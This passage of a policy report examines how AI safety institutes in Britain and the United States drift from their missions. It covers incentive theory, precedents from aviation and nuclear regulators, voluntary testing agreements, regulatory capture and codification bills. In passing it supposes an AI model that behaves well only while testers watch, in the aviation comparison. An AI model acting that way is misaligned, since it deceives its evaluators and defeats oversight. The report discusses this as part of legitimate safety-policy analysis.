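μᵢ is the average score that the worker's effort produces, C is the personal cost of the effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σᵢ² is the amount of random error in measure i. The last term grows with the error because a large bonus for a badly measured task makes the worker's income riskier, and the employer has to pay extra for the worker to accept that risk. Such tasks therefore usually earn small bonuses or none. But if C depends only on total effort, a large bonus for a well-measured task draws effort away from the worker's other tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom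 conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for the tasks that compete with it, and that sometimes a flat wage is best.

Officials seldom receive such bonuses, but promotions, budgets and praise from ministers can have the same effect. An FAA manager can point to a certificate issued on schedule but has no record of the crashes that careful work prevented. If a certificate is delayed, the manufacturer notices at once and can complain to Congress.

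A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agency has 10 units of effort to divide between safety, s, and growth, g, and it chooses the split that maximises

a√s + b√g

The weights a and b represent how strongly the agency's superiors reward each goal. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. At the best split, the agency cannot gain by moving a little effort from one goal to the other, so a/(2√s) = b/(2√g), which gives

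s/g = (a/b)²

If the weights are equal, the agency puts 5 units into each goal. If its superiors double the weight on growth, safety gets 2 units and growth gets 8. Safety work has fallen by 60%, although nobody has cut the budget or shown less appreciation of safety. Because of the diminishing returns, what that work achieves falls by only about 37%.

More money does not fully make up for the change. With 20 units of effort and the same weights, the agency spends 4 on safety, less than the 5 it spent before the change, when it was half the size. Reducing the weight on growth from 2 to 1.5 in the original agency raises safety only from 2 units to about 3. If Congress declares safety the highest priority but the agency's superiors keep rewarding growth twice as much, the split stays at 2 and 8, because the weights depend on how those superiors treat the agency.

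In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Biber (2009) applies this reasoning to American agencies with several goals. His main prediction, as Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) summarised it, is that agencies will consistently do badly on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones, because success on them brings few rewards. An AI safety institute can easily count the agreements it signs with companies or the standards adopted abroad, but will find it much harder to count the failures of control that its research may prevent ten years from now.

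As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, who can have strong incentives, and tasks that are hard to measure to another, who should have weak ones. This is an argument for separate agencies. But they warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work. A factory worker who makes a product quickly cannot leave its quality to a colleague, and an engineer who certifies an aircraft decides both how safe it is and when the airline can start flying it.

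### Splitting the agency

In 1954, Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission both to build up a civilian nuclear industry and to license its reactors. By the early 1970s, critics accused the commission of playing down its own researchers' doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Research and promotion went to another agency, which soon became part of the Energy Department. The International Atomic Energy Agency still combines promotion with inspection.

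The split did not immediately change the regulators' outlook, because the NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated. James Q. Wilson's account of agency culture would predict this, since the staff had kept their habits and colleagues. The split probably made those habits easier to change, because nobody at the NRC had a legal duty to defend the industry's growth.

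The Interior Department took a similar step in 2010. Its Minerals Management Service leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules on the rigs. In April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and led to a spill of several million barrels of oil. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) describes how the department began to dissolve the service about a month later. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the service had "three distinct and conflicting missions". A separate revenue office opened that October, and a year later the department divided leasing and safety between two new bureaus.

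All three successors still answered to the interior secretary, so the conflict between drilling and safety had moved from the head of the service to the head of the department. The safety bureau can state its case without first weighing it against revenue, and a secretary who overrules it has to do so more openly. But the new structure gives no protection against a secretary who strongly prefers drilling.

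Carrigan tested the common belief that conflicting missions had caused the disaster. Using performance ratings for a broad set of federal agencies, he found that regulators with other major functions did perform worse on average. But he found that combining the functions is sometimes better than dividing them, because work that serves conflicting goals may still need close coordination, and politicians and the public affect an agency's priorities whatever its structure. The Minerals Management Service worked for presidents and Congresses who often wanted more offshore oil and who would have pressured a separate safety bureau too.

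The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a clearer example of the limits of separation. After the financial crisis, Congress took consumer protection away from several banking regulators and gave it to this new bureau, whose only purpose was to protect consumers. Yet Mick Mulvaney narrowed the bureau's work when he took charge in 2017. A separate agency does not have to trade protection against another goal, but a president can still appoint a leader who does not believe in protection.

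### How promotion returned to nuclear regulation

After about half a century, politicians began to reverse the NRC's separation from promotion. Critics argued that a regulator concerned only with reactor accidents ignores the harm done when reactors are not built, such as air pollution from the coal plants that run in their place. This serious argument won support from both parties. The ADVANCE Act passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would be efficient and not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a mission of protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology.

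Congress did not order the NRC to promote the industry, and a regulator can be quicker without being less careful. But President Trump went considerably further in May 2025, when he issued an executive order telling the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power as well as the risks. He also told it to reconsider the model it uses to estimate harm from low doses of radiation. The order was part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The next month, he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's commissioners.

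Under the multitask model, the deadline may affect the NRC's work more than its new mission statement does. Anyone can see whether a review took more than 18 months, and the order proposed to enforce that limit by capping the fees that the NRC charges applicants by the hour. It is much harder to see whether a reviewer stopped asking questions too early, and serious reactor accidents are so rare that even a large fall in review quality might not show in the accident record for decades.

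Both were open changes of policy, and the ADVANCE Act had unusually broad political support. Whether they have also caused mission drift depends on how reviews now work, for example how often managers overrule reviewers and which questions reviewers have stopped asking.

### The case for a combined mandate

People who defend combined mandates usually begin by citing the agency's expertise. When Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve in 2010, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that the central bank's knowledge of finance made it a better supervisor. Carrigan recounts that supporters also thought supervision gave the central bank useful information for setting monetary policy. Critics feared that the Federal Reserve might use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own mistakes as a supervisor. Congress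 left supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a senior post to give supervision more weight.

Contact with an industry can also make safety rules more realistic. Officials who help companies develop a technology learn which tests are practical and where engineers take shortcuts. An AI institute that wrote its guidance without talking to developers might require a test that takes longer to run than the model stays in use.

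A combined agency also has better access to information, because companies tell more to officials they trust. The 1996 law that removed "promoting" from the FAA's duties also allowed the agency to keep voluntarily submitted safety information confidential if disclosure would discourage companies from providing it. AI safety institutes depend even more on voluntary cooperation, since most cannot compel a company to share a model. But confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials acted on what they learned.

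These are all claims that work on one goal makes work on the other more productive. Holmstrom and Milgrom left most such effects out of their analysis of the multitask model. If the effects are large, an agency that puts no effort into promoting industry may achieve less for safety than one that puts in a little. That would justify technical cooperation with companies, but not judging a safety body by the companies' sales.

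Giving an agency a single mission also has drawbacks. Lee (2019) points out two ways to do it. The agency can put one of its duties first, which encourages it to neglect the others, or Congress can move the others to different agencies, which is expensive. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* finds that staff who have to support and restrain the same people are less certain how their work relates to their agency's goals, which helps explain why such agencies do worse. But like Lee, it also concludes that ranking the goals can lead to neglect, and it adds that separating them inside the agency can lead to poor coordination.

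Aviation's long-term safety record is the best evidence against blaming the dual mandate for everything. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimate that the worldwide risk of death in an accident or attack on a commercial flight was about 1 in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977. It fell to about 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–97 and about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. The figures cover many countries' regulators, so they cannot isolate the effect of American law. But the FAA had a promotional duty during most of the first three decades of this decline, and the trend shows no obvious break in 1996, when that duty ended.

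Two features of aviation may have kept the goals of growth and safety unusually well aligned. Crashes are public and frighten customers, so airlines and manufacturers have strong commercial reasons to prevent them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which has no duty to promote the industry, also investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The United States has no equivalent investigator for AI, and many of AI's harms are much harder to see than a crash. A job applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn why, and a model that behaves well only while testers are watching will look safe to them. An AI institute with a dual mandate would probably still look hard for flaws that could publicly embarrass a company. It would have much less reason to look for bias or hidden misbehaviour, because neither customers nor ministers would notice if it stopped.

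## How dependence on AI companies can bend a safety body

Most AI safety institutes need a company's consent before they can test its unreleased models. This gives companies some influence over an institute's work, whether or not they mean to use it. The FAA, by contrast, can refuse to certify an aircraft, so even a manufacturer that does much of its own checking needs the agency's approval.

An institute needs access to a model some weeks before release, preferably with its safeguards weakened. It also needs technical detail, such as how the developer trained the model and what the company's own tests found, because testers who lack it may misread their results. Testing takes a lot of computing power. A closed model, which the public cannot download, usually runs on its developer's computers even while officials test it, so the developer can limit how many attempts they make. An institute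 also needs staff who could earn more at the companies. In a policy brief for Mila, a research institute in Montreal, von Knebel notes that private-sector pay makes it hard for AI regulators to recruit specialists.

### How a voluntary testing agreement works

American law gives the government no clear way to compel a company to disclose a model. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined the most promising legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require testing of AI models, but President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025. Ball and Frazier argue that the act's power to gather information is meant for inspecting things like a company's books and records, and does not fit the forced disclosure of a model.

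The US centre therefore signs a memorandum of understanding with each company. Its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The centre planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements after testing a model, and the company would decide whether to make them.

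In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These support testing in classified facilities, and NIST said evaluators from across government may take part. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that the centre had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new government changed the terms of testing without any legislation. The stated aim in 2024 was to study capabilities and safety risks, and by 2026 it included understanding "the state of international AI competition".

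In Britain, ministers have signed broader memoranda that cover testing alongside economic growth and public services. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), published on the day Kyle renamed the institute, has one clause on the institute, continuing an existing research partnership. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) contains the firmest promise, "priority technical access" for the institute to the company's most advanced models, and lasts 36 months. All three are voluntary and not legally binding.

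None of the British memoranda contains terms on what testers may publish, whether a company can ask for changes to a report, or how either side can withdraw. The two American announcements leave out the same points. The institutes may have settled these points in other agreements with the companies, but outsiders cannot check. Where no binding agreement exists, a company can end the arrangement by not sharing its next model. A separate research agreement between the UK institute and Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, according to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Joint authorship presumably gives the company a say in the text, which is normal in research but would be a problem in a safety test report.

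The British government also uses the companies' products. Officials use OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort responses to public consultations, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Anthropic announced that its engineers would work alongside civil servants on an AI assistant for the government's website. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it bids for contracts. This protects rival bidders, but a ministry that has built a public service on a company's model still has a reason to hope that testers find no serious problems with the model.

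Companies have their own reasons to cooperate with government testing. Ball and Frazier point out that a company would look reckless if it skipped the tests and its model then helped criminals carry out cyberattacks. Cooperation may also help companies avoid compulsory testing. Withdrawing would therefore hurt a company, but an institute might soften a report even without a threat to withdraw, if its managers feared that blunt criticism would lose them access to the next model.

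### Capture theory and its standard of proof

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed that regulatory commissions pass through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger at an industry leads to a new commission, which starts out energetic but inexperienced. As the public loses interest, the commission grows comfortable with the industry, and in old age it mostly protects existing companies.

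In 1971, George Stigler made the stronger claim that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now closely associate the article with that idea. In Stigler's theory, companies seek rules that keep out competitors, and politicians supply those rules in exchange for votes and money.

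Neither theory fits AI safety institutes very well. The oldest institutes are only three years old and have cooperated with the industry from the start, so they never had a combative early period. Most cannot license companies, so they cannot keep competitors out of the market. A closer parallel is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" although its supervision was almost entirely nominal. An AI company could use voluntary tests in the same way, to reassure the public while keeping the final decision for itself. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, caution that Olney's letter was a prediction and does not prove that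 the commission came to serve the railways.

Later research describes subtler forms of capture. In information capture, officials depend on an industry for facts, or receive so much technical material that only well-funded groups can keep up. In what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, officials come to share an industry's assumptions through social ties, a common identity or admiration for its leaders. AI regulation seems especially prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

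Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture too readily. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

- define the public interest in a way that others could dispute and show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

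Showing that a policy benefits companies, or that they had a motive, is not enough to meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss accept that using it may mean missing real cases. They also distinguish weak capture, in which the public still gains something from regulation, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely.

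### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Experts raised concerns about direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. Only one interviewee mentioned flooding officials with information.

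Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, while Stigler had worried about strict rules that shut out competitors. But most did not think American AI policy was already captured. The study records the opinions of a small group, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Its interviews also focused on US policy as a whole, so they give only indirect evidence about the institutes.

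One interviewee who had worked in Congress said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, which they know better than anyone else. Staff at an institute that only does technical testing must understand those details to catch a company's mistakes, but the more they focus on them, the less they may ask whether the company chose the right risks to measure.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of corporate influence and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles covered negotiations over the EU's AI Act and summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The most common kinds of mechanism involved shaping public debate and evading or contesting existing laws. Companies and governments often justified them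 by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. Journalists write more about disputes than about routine cooperation, so the count is a poor measure of how often companies succeed. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that companies were not overwhelming officials with information through public comments, which is one form of information capture. The study used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. But an AI safety institute gets its most important information through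 confidential access to companies' models, which universities and campaign groups cannot provide.

### Staff who move between companies and institutes

Most of the public evidence on staff movement comes from individual careers. Paul Christiano of the US centre and Jade Leung of the UK institute, for example, had both previously worked at OpenAI. There are no public figures for how many institute staff later join the companies whose models they tested. People who study regulatory capture usually worry about moves in this direction, because officials may go easy on a future employer.

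Wei and colleagues found that experts disagreed about how much this "revolving door" matters. Some thought it was not yet a major problem in AI. Others expected it to grow once governments began to enforce AI rules, because people who had helped write the rules would be valuable to companies. One compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when almost all credible experts had ties to the industry.

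Hiring from AI companies can strengthen an institute because former developers know where to look for flaws. It could also bring in the companies' view of which risks matter. For example, researchers from leading AI companies may take loss of control more seriously than bias because their former colleagues do.

### Whether the institutes have been captured

Carpenter and Moss's standard requires a definition of the public interest. An article in ProMarket suggests using the aims that Congress has written into law. The UK institute and the US centre have no statutes of their own, so their founding purposes are the nearest substitute. A new government may reasonably reject those purposes, but they at least give critics something definite to argue about.

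| Change | Away from the founding purpose? | Toward companies' interests? | Did companies cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute drops bias, 2025 | Yes | Possibly, since it no longer looks for one kind of flaw | No public evidence |
| US centre told to resist foreign regulation, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unknown; companies often oppose regulation, but no request for this task is public |
| US centre stops publishing assessments of American models | Probably | Probably, since criticism stays private | Unknown; the reported instruction of June 2026 came from officials |

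All three cases at least partly meet the first two parts of the standard, but none meets the third, so capture is unproven. This is fairly weak evidence that companies had no influence, because private meetings leave few public traces. An institute that softened its reports to protect its access would also not meet the standard, since the company might have done nothing to cause the softening.

The US centre's silence about American models fits this worry about access, but the UK institute also depends on access and has still published findings about an American model. In documents released with their models, OpenAI and Anthropic have also listed vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. Voluntary testing can therefore produce unwelcome findings, although the companies chose to publish these and could have left others out.

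OpenAI's support for a stronger, better-funded US centre suggests that companies don't simply want weak testers. But a company may prefer a well-funded voluntary centre to a regulator that can block its products. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation more in public than in private.

### Whether politicians are the larger danger

Politicians or their officials made most of the documented changes at the two institutes, including the new remits and the reported pause in the US centre's reports. The White House removed Collin Burns, reportedly in part because he had worked for Anthropic. His removal is hard to reconcile with capture by the AI industry as a whole, though it would be compatible with influence by Anthropic's rivals.

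Companies may also have less freedom to refuse tests than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the American arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It argues that companies that decline tests will probably face retaliation, citing the export controls on Anthropic's models. But Anthropic said that it had worked with officials to test its model and had received assurances that the model was safe, so the episode suggests that the government may punish even a company that cooperates. That could make other companies less willing to share what they know.

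The British institute's dependence on American companies also makes it vulnerable to the American government, even when no company objects to its findings. In September 2026, the institute lost early access to new models for 17 days at the White House's request.

The evidence so far suggests that political direction has changed these institutes more than company pressure has. But the two can overlap, because a company can try to influence an institute through its political superiors. Transformer named several business leaders among those with influence over the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers the capture of legislators as well as agencies, so a minister's order could itself result from capture. Investigators would then need to examine the minister's meetings and correspondence, because the institute's records might show only that it followed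 instructions.

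## What a statute protects and what it does not

The UK institute and the US centre were both created by executive decision, so later governments could redirect them without a vote in any legislature. A common proposal for preventing this is codification, which means establishing such a body in statute. Several bills in the US Congress would codify the American centre, and a British minister promised a similar law in 2024. Neither country had passed such a law by early December 2026.

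### What it takes to undo a public body

| Legal basis | Example | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Decision by a minister or department | The UK institute and the US centre | Another decision by the same office |
| Executive order | President Biden's 2023 order on AI testing | A president's signature |
| Line in a spending bill | The US centre's $10 million | It lapses unless Congress renews it |
| Statute | The Federal Aviation Administration | A new law |
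| Treaty | The International Atomic Energy Agency | One country can leave, but it cannot close the body |

A line in a spending bill shows that Congress knows a body exists and is willing to fund it for that year only. A treaty best protects a body from any single government. For example, North Korea left the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1994, and the agency continued without it. But treaties take years to negotiate, and no AI safety institute is based on one. A few have some basis in legislation, including the EU's AI Office under the AI Act and South Korea's institute under its AI Basic Act.

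A statute protects a body better in the United States than in Britain, where a government with a Commons majority can usually repeal it. But a British repeal takes months and involves a public debate, whereas Peter Kyle changed the UK institute's remit with a speech and a press release.

### How long American agencies last

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) tracks 426 US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 251 of them (59%) were gone, although the article gives the figure as 62%. Political scientists used to think that agencies almost never close. A 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 had ended, but it left out every agency both created and closed between 1923 and 1973, an omission that Lewis corrected for.

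Lewis then estimated how various conditions changed an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the hazard by about 67%. When one party held both the presidency and Congress, the hazard roughly doubled. In his simpler model, these effects multiply:

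relative hazard = exp(0.52u + 0.67g − 0.73s)

Here u is 1 if the president is from the other party, g is 1 if one party controls the presidency and Congress, and s is 1 if a statute created the agency. Each is otherwise 0. The formula gives these values, relative to an agency with no statute, a friendly president and divided government:

| Political conditions | No statute | Statute |
|---|---|---|
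| Friendly president, divided government | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unfriendly president, divided government | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Friendly president, one party in control | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Unfriendly president, one party in control | 3.3 | 1.6 |

In 2025 the US centre was in the worst position in the table, with no statute, a president from the other party and a Congress that his party controlled. A statute would have halved its risk, but that risk would still have been higher than the risk to an agency without a statute in calmer times.

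These figures probably exaggerate how much a statute by itself protects an agency. Agencies with many supporters in Congress are more likely to get a statute, and that support might have protected them without one. Lewis also left out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual, so a small testing unit inside NIST is not much like the agencies in his sample.

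### A body can outlive its mission

Lewis counted an agency as terminated only if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, nor did a move whole into a larger organisation. By this definition the US centre has survived two renamings and a new mandate. Lewis notes that the share of terminated agencies would be higher if he had included those whose mission had changed so much that they were fundamentally different. His results therefore show that a statute helps a body stay open, but not that it helps the body keep its purpose. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, kept its statute when Mick Mulvaney narrowed its work.

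An agency's work can also continue after the agency closes, because governments usually transfer it elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board to carry out the remaining functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence around the same time, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. An AI safety institute's research on loss of control could survive this way too, if another agency wanted the researchers.

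The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, one of Lewis's examples, shows the risk of publishing unwelcome research. Its cotton price forecasts angered members of Congress, and a community survey it conducted in Mississippi angered Southern conservatives because it touched on race. When the Eisenhower administration took office, the agriculture secretary closed the bureau and divided its work between two other services.

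### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9363, has advanced further than any other codification bill. Sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, it would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, according to the text drafted two days before its introduction. The centre's three activities would be measuring the risks of AI systems, "including national security risks and economic security risks"; helping companies and agencies exchange information about those risks; and ensuring "continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation.

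The third activity would put a competitiveness aim into law. This aim is milder than the "dominance" of standards in the centre's current mandate, and leadership in evaluation could serve safety. But the bill does not rank the three activities, just as Congress did not rank the FAA's duties in 1958.

The director's detailed duties mention security and reliability but not safety. They include guarding models against theft and tampering, testing for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and supporting voluntary standards on subjects such as interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The director may also evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system". Research on loss of control would fit under several of these duties, but the director could legally drop it.

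The bill requires the director to evaluate frontier systems from American companies as well as those from foreign adversaries. This is one of its more useful clauses, since the centre appears to have stopped publishing assessments of American models. But the director need only publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", and the centre may not release information supplied by a company without that company's consent. The centre can test open-weight Chinese models without any company's consent, so it could comply fully with the law and still publish assessments only of those models.

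Two clauses would give the centre more influence inside government. One would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. The other would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This would make it harder for a commerce secretary to keep a worrying result from the president's staff. Neither clause would bring the result to Congress or the public.

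The director's duties to consult also matter if McCubbins and colleagues are right that procedures keep an agency close to the groups its founders favoured. The director must consult the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. Before publishing standards, the director must also consult AI developers, but has no equivalent duty to consult consumer and civil rights groups.

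The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules, and no government in the United States could use the information a company gives the centre to regulate that company's related activities. This should make companies more willing to share what they know. It also means that if a company disclosed a danger to the centre, a state regulator could not act on the basis of that disclosure.

The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the present appropriation. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress decides each year how much to provide. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called the money "insufficient" at the committee meeting on the bill. He offered amendments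 to raise it to $100 million a year and to remove the limit on experts, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Committee chairman Brian Babin thought the centre might need even more, but his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* warned against authorising it in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill".

The White House has not opposed a larger budget. At a July hearing, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could "benefit from more resources", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported.

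Finally, the section creating the centre would expire five years after enactment. Opponents would have to pass a law to abolish the centre before then, but its legal protection would lapse at the deadline unless supporters passed a law to extend it. If the bill became law early in 2027, the section would expire in the last year of the next president's term. A commerce secretary could presumably then keep the centre open without a statute, as now, but could also close it.

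### The other bills

Obernolte also wants to codify the centre as part of a much larger package. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft for comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covers the centre in section 102. It would also stop states from enforcing many of their own AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Unlike the separate bill, the draft would make anyone who wants a permanent federal testing body but also values state regulation decide which matters more.

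In July Obernolte introduced another part of the package, the FRONTIER Act, as a separate bill. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These duties would fall on companies, so some outside scrutiny of their models could continue even if a president redirected the centre.

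U.S. senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have proposed a centre with a different emphasis. Under their *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The bill lists 17 functions. Some, such as examining safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, resemble the existing centre's work. Others are very different, such as listing occupations that need more training and finding techniques "to promote the development of artificial intelligence". The section on the centre gives it no budget and sets no end date.

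The Senate bill would bring a wider range of people into the centre's work than Obernolte's would. NIST would have to set up a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, and consult it at least every three months. If the centre dropped a line of research, these groups could draw attention to it. They might learn little about individual models, though, because only the centre and the company concerned could see material the company had marked confidential.

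| Proposal | Latest step on record |
|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Approved unanimously by the House science committee, 25 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Released as a draft for comment, 4 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House, 23 July 2026 |
| Young–Cantwell bill (S. 3952) | Introduced and sent to the Senate commerce committee, 26 February 2026 |

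In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still listed the June committee vote as the last action on H.R. 9363. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

### How a statute fixes its authors' aims

Young and Cantwell first proposed their bill in 2024, when Cantwell chaired the commerce committee. That version would have authorised the "U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The committee approved it, and its sponsors hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They failed because a few Republican senators objected, including Ted Cruz, who now chairs the committee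 (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026). When the bill returned in 2026, the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026) said it reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the centre.

The same two senators tried to codify a safety institute under one president and a standards and innovation centre under the next. They had good reason to change the bill, because it needed votes from the new majority and the new president's signature. But a statute passed now would make it harder for a later president to undo the changes of 2025, as well as to close the centre. If Obernolte's bill passed, for example, a president would need Congress's agreement to drop its leadership aim. The expiry date limits this problem, but it also means that a hostile Congress could let the centre lapse five years later.

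If Congress had enacted the 2024 version, the institute's legal name would have kept the word "safety", and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would have needed Congress to remove it. It is less clear whether the statute would have changed the institute's work. The FAA's experience after 1996 suggests that general wording about priorities has little effect unless an agency's superiors act on it.

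Obernolte's bill is also likely to influence the centre's priorities through its reporting requirements. Every year the commerce secretary would have to send Congress the centre's budget, goals and performance measures, which would help outsiders detect drift. The report would also have to compare American and adversary AI systems, and describe new capabilities that could affect national or economic security. It would not have to cover research on loss of control or how many evaluations the centre kept secret. With $20 million for a long list of duties, a director would have to neglect some of them, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that the neglected work would be work that Congress does not ask about.

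### What the act would have changed in 2025 and 2026

If Obernolte's bill had already been law when Trump returned to office, Lutnick could not have closed the centre without Congress. This matters because research on loss of control can continue under an unsympathetic mandate, but not if the centre is closed. Lutnick could still have issued most of the June 2025 mandate, because the bill combines security testing with American leadership. The bill does not include the instruction to resist foreign regulation, but officials could have defended it as a way to maintain that leadership.

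The bill would have helped the centre more in June 2026, when Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies in charge of classified cyber tests. It makes classified evaluations part of the centre's job and would have given its director a place in formal White House talks about the new system. It might not have helped with the export controls on Anthropic's models, because Transformer's account suggests that a few people close to the president made that decision outside the interagency meetings the director would have had a right to attend.

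The bill would not have protected Collin Burns, whom the administration replaced within days of choosing him as director. It requires the director to be qualified but sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. It also would not have prevented the reported pause in publications. Officials could have asked the director to use his discretion not to publish, and replaced him if he refused.

### Britain's promised statute

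Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year. The law would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. By the summer of 2025 he had postponed the bill to a later session of Parliament. A new session opened in May 2026, but in December the institute still had no statute.

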